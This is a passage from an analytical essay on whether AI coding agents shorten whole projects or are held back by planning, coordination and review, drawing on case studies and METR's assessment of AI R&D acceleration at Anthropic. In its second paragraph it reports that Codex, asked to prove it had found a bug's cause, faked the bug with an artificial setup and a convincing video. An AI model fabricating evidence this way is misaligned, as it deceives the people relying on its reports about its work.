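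Practitioners can also identify a real bottleneck but wrongly assume it is unavoidable. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu agrees that one person with agents can easily produce more code than ten people can review. But after ten years at Centaur, a chip designer that didn't review code by default, Luu is comfortable releasing code that no human has reviewed. Centaur relied on about 1,000 machines that constantly generated and ran tests, and it shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year.

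Centaur achieved this with as many test engineers as designers, and Luu estimates that testing took about 55% of all effort. Today's agents make such testing much less work, but in Luu's experience they are poor at deciding what to test and need a person to direct them. They can also produce false evidence. When Luu asked Codex to prove that it had found the cause of a bug, it built an artificial setup to fake the bug and made a convincing video of it.

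How much of this applies to a project depends on who is doing it and for whom. One developer estimated that AI had let them finish a personal project in one month that would have taken a team six months, but said they would never work that fast in their job, where a mistake would affect millions of people. A senior engineer complained of being asked, after six months of meetings about something, when it would be ready. Another developer had worked in places where people decided what to build quite quickly and then spent a month or two building it. At a company like that, a coding agent could shorten most of the project.

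## Whether AI also speeds up planning and coordination

Most of the Amdahl's law calculations assumed that the 36 days of the customer region project not spent on coding would stay the same or grow. If agents made coding five times faster and the other steps also took half as long, the project would take 22.8 days instead of 60, a speedup of 2.63. Instant coding with no change to the other steps would give a speedup of only 1.67. Anyone who expects AI to shorten projects dramatically therefore has to show that it also shortens planning and coordination.

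Planning and coordination can take up less of a project for different reasons. People may do the same work faster, as when Ben approves a change in ten minutes because an agent has already traced its effects. They may have less of it to do, as when they no longer need a meeting. Or the work may move to someone else. If Ana stops asking the payment team for advice but Ben spends his evenings correcting her agents' mistakes, the project as a whole may be no faster, even though Ana's part looks faster.

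The argument that AI speeds up planning and coordination rests on three claims: agents can answer questions that developers used to ask colleagues, one person can do work that used to need several, and long advance planning is unnecessary when code takes little effort to write.

### Asking an agent instead of a colleague

A question to a colleague delays a project only if work can't continue without the answer. An agent can remove that delay only if somebody has recorded the answer where the agent can find it. The person asking must also need information rather than permission, because an agent can't give permission for another team. An agent may be able to remove the delay caused by Ana's question about why the checkout code rounds the tax twice, if an old ticket explains it, but not the delay caused by her request for Ben's approval.

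Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's September report. Researchers at OpenAI ask other teams for technical help in shared channels, and daily posts in one of the main channels have fallen. As far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel where people answer them. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, so they probably didn't have less to ask about.

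The posts were requests to other teams, where the longest waits usually occur. But OpenAI counted posts, not days of waiting, and its count leaves out direct messages to colleagues. Troubleshooting an experiment also mostly involves finding information. The figures don't show whether researchers wait less for approvals.

Fewer questions could speed up approvals by giving Ben's team more time for them, and even a little extra time makes a big difference to a team near its limit. But the OpenAI team that dropped its office hours used the time to improve other systems, and the payment team might also use its extra time for other work.

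Fung (2026), director of engineering for the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, describes a similar change there in *Running an AI-native engineering org*. Developers used to begin by finding the person who had written a piece of code. Now they first work out what they need to know, such as what caused a new fault or why the team made a certain decision, and ask Claude. They still talk to a person when they need an expert to answer a customer. Fung also reports that new engineers contribute real code within their first week and become effective much sooner than they did a year ago.

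Agents may also help a company find out whom it needs to ask. *Building an AI-native engineering team*, an OpenAI guide for managers that cites figures from August 2025, recommends having an agent read a feature's description, compare it with the code and list the services involved. OpenAI says this used to take hours or days of searching, and that teams can now decide faster with fewer meetings.

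For the customer region, an agent could produce the list of 12 services on the first morning, along with a few open questions, such as what to do about records that have no delivery address. That might take a day or two off the five days of planning, but the four teams would still have to agree on the answers. The guide leaves priorities, sequencing and trade-offs to people, and says estimating the size of a job still requires human judgment.

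OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents they recommend, and neither gives figures for time spent in meetings. Most developers surveyed in *The Fast and Spurious* noticed no change in their meetings, but the survey dates from 2025, when fewer people used agents.

### One person instead of a squad

An engineer who builds a whole feature alone doesn't have to hand any of it to a colleague. This requires the engineer to know enough to judge the agents' work in every area, and the owners of the affected services must permit the changes. As the coordination matrix showed, the engineer still has to coordinate with the people who approve the edits, though not with other editors.

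*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer built a digital signature platform for people without an account at the bank. The original plan called for four people and six three-week work periods. The platform had four services and a user interface, with code in nine repositories, and had to work with older systems.

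The engineer used agents at every stage. One agent, with access to documents about digital signatures, helped turn the bank's needs into requirements. Devin, a coding agent, read all nine repositories and drafted detailed specifications. The engineer then wrote the business rules and screens with GitHub Copilot, checking each piece of code, while Devin built routine parts, such as message queues, on its own. Automatic checks blocked any feature whose tests covered less than 90% of the code.

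The engineer delivered all five features in nine weeks instead of 18. Four people working for 18 weeks would have put in 72 person-weeks, so the engineer used one-eighth of the effort and half the elapsed time. This fits the reported saving of more than 85% in staffing costs. The nine weeks don't include the time of the accessibility specialist who signed off each feature by hand, or of the person who tested it before release.

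Individual work items weren't finished any faster as the project went on. Their lead time, which includes waiting, averaged 15 days in the first work period, 20 in the second and 18 in the third. Vilas Boas and colleagues link this to testing windows, accessibility sign-offs and handoffs to other people. Over the same period, the engineer's output per hour, measured in the bank's complexity points, rose 5.4-fold, but the number of finished items only rose from seven to nine. Part of the rise in points came from the scoring system, which gives no points for setting up repositories and more for screens than for equally hard back-end work.

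Most of the researchers work for the bank, and the engineer took part in the study. No second squad built the same thing, so the researchers compared the result with a plan and the team's past record. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, so the same setup might do better now.

The result may not carry over to a company where many teams own the services. All four services belonged to the same project, so the engineer didn't need another team's permission to change them. The most common cause of rework was undocumented contracts with older systems, and the engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the need for good specifications and knowledge of the institution limited the approach more than the models did. Few people could have that depth of knowledge across accounts, payments and reporting.

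In Logic's *Your Team Uses AI. Why Aren't You 10x Faster?*, a co-founder of the six-person startup reports that AI writes over 95% of its code and that it releases hundreds of features a month. To plan a feature, an agent interviews the person who wants it, searching the code and the web before each question to make the question useful. The company completes more than 200 code reviews a month, many within minutes. The co-founder, a former director of engineering at Salesforce, Lyft and Twitter, says reviews at large organisations often take days.

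The co-founder gives much of the credit to the company's size. The six people sit within earshot of one another and have one short recurring meeting a month. They could probably work this way without AI, but AI may have increased how much six people can build. Brooks's formula gives 15 pairs for six people and 190 for 20. If AI lets six people build what used to take 20, most of the coordination is no longer needed, even if people coordinate no faster than before.

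This seems to me a better argument than the claim that agents speed up meetings, but it's hard to apply to an existing company.

A small team that took over all 12 services would also have to keep them running and know the tax rules. Cataldo and Herbsleb's data suggest that cutting staff might not greatly reduce how much each person has to coordinate. One reader replied to the co-founder that large, old codebases contain forgotten requirements, which people discover only when a harmless-looking change breaks everything.

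### Planning less because code is cheap

Companies plan partly because building the wrong thing is expensive. When Fung joined the Claude Code team, the team wrote a six-month roadmap, which was out of date by the third month because Claude Code had changed so much. The team now plans "just in time". Developers build a prototype or open a pull request and discuss the design there instead of writing a design document. The team acts on feedback from the many colleagues inside Anthropic who try the prototype, and it holds few product reviews.

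This works if mistakes are easy to undo, if users can try the prototype soon, and if other teams don't need much notice. The Claude Code team meets all three conditions unusually well. Its members and many of their colleagues use the product every day.

The customer region project only partly meets these conditions. Sales managers can try a prototype of the report on Tuesday and reject it on Wednesday with little work wasted, but a wrong tax rule is harder to undo once customers have paid. The payment team also needs advance notice of the release because it can't release anything while the accountants are closing the books. Other teams still need a roadmap to see when they will be needed, even if code is quicker to write.

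Some of the planning has probably also moved into pull requests, where design discussions take up reviewers' time. Fung names code review, verification and security as the team's new bottlenecks. Claude handles style, many bugs and the tests, but people still review legal risks and security-sensitive code. Fung gives no figures for how long a feature took before and after these changes.

Companies can also drop unnecessary coordination without AI. On an earlier team, Fung noticed that people in a large weekly meeting worked on their laptops until it was their turn to report. Fung asked why the team had the meeting, and they cancelled it.

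The table separates the three outcomes in these accounts.

| Account | What got faster | What people needed less | What moved | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research staff | No figures for waiting | Help from support teams | Troubleshooting, to researchers and agents | Sells Codex |
| Fung, Claude Code team | New engineers' first contributions | Roadmaps, design documents and product reviews | Some design discussion, to reviewers | Anthropic sells Claude Code |
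| Vilas Boas and colleagues | The whole project | Coordination within the squad | Three colleagues' work, to one engineer and agents | Studied their own project |
| Logic | Requirements and reviews | Meetings, largely because of its size | Routine review, to AI | Describes its own company |

### What OpenAI's agents do and how often they succeed

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by purpose, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, output grew in every category. Code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and technical help and monitoring also grew markedly. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

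OpenAI measured this in tokens, which understates planning because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In the November report, agents working without help succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users (25%). These rates suggest that coding is not always easier for AI than the other work in a project.

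In the customer region project, the task closest to monitoring is watching a staged release for faults. An agent could do this for the payment team and save it some effort. The release would still take three days, because it is staged to give faults time to appear.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI found that researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff changing areas and the aftermath of a security incident in July. It calls the count a proxy for effort. A breakdown by research area can't show whether people spent less of their week planning or waiting.

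Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the full team without them, the agents raise output per person by about two thirds. This estimate is rough and rests on an imaginary choice, but it supports the idea that agents can replace some colleagues.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

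The most serious challenge to the bottleneck argument is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

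Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was close to 1.3 or 3.

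METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

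Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether planning and coordination will hold progress back. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the result unsurprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same.

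*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is more critical of how little the public can see. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

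Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speedup of researchers' own work must be much larger than two. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If only the methods improved faster, they must have improved more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, then

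pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute keeps growing as before, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 to account for good ideas becoming harder to find, but stresses the uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Cotra takes a tenfold increase to mean that researchers can do everything ten times faster, including reading and talking. If they spent a tenth of their time in meetings that AI couldn't shorten, Amdahl's law would limit them to a speedup of 10 even if everything else were instant. So if Cotra is right, AI must already have shortened much of the coordination at Anthropic or made it unnecessary.

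The result depends on a formula in which extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. With equal weights and the much lower elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues fitted to GitHub data, no amount of labour would double the pace. The staff's estimates support the result only weakly, because METR has repeatedly found such estimates too high.

### Why research may speed up more than a product change

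METR's result is still hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck view. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its original level. The Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed spent 11% of their week coding new features. If AI had sped up only 11% of the work, the overall speedup couldn't have exceeded 1.12. To reach 1.7, AI must have sped up or removed at least 42% of what determined the pace of research. That could include debugging, running experiments and analysing the results, as well as some coordination.

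People at Anthropic presumably kept making the important decisions while this happened, since METR found models barely good enough at tasks that require judgment. One explanation is that experiments can replace some of the judgment. Researchers who disagree about which of ten ideas is best can have agents test all ten and compare the scores. The four teams can't settle the meaning of a customer region by experiment, because somebody has to ask the accountants which address determines the tax.

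AI companies also give their researchers far more computing power than most developers get. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, according to EconoTimes. That would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

METR's figure is also a rate of improvement, which is a poor guide to how long any one project takes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. This may not mean that each project takes half as long, because a company can also improve its models faster by working on more ideas at once. At Itaú, the engineer finished the whole project in half the planned time, while individual pieces of work still took 15 to 20 days.

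Researchers can also switch to other work when one project stalls. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and the computing power assigned to those models fell by 59% in a week. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total across the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. If the payment team can't release the customer region until the accountants have closed the books, Ana can work on another feature in the meantime, but customers still have to wait for the delayed one.
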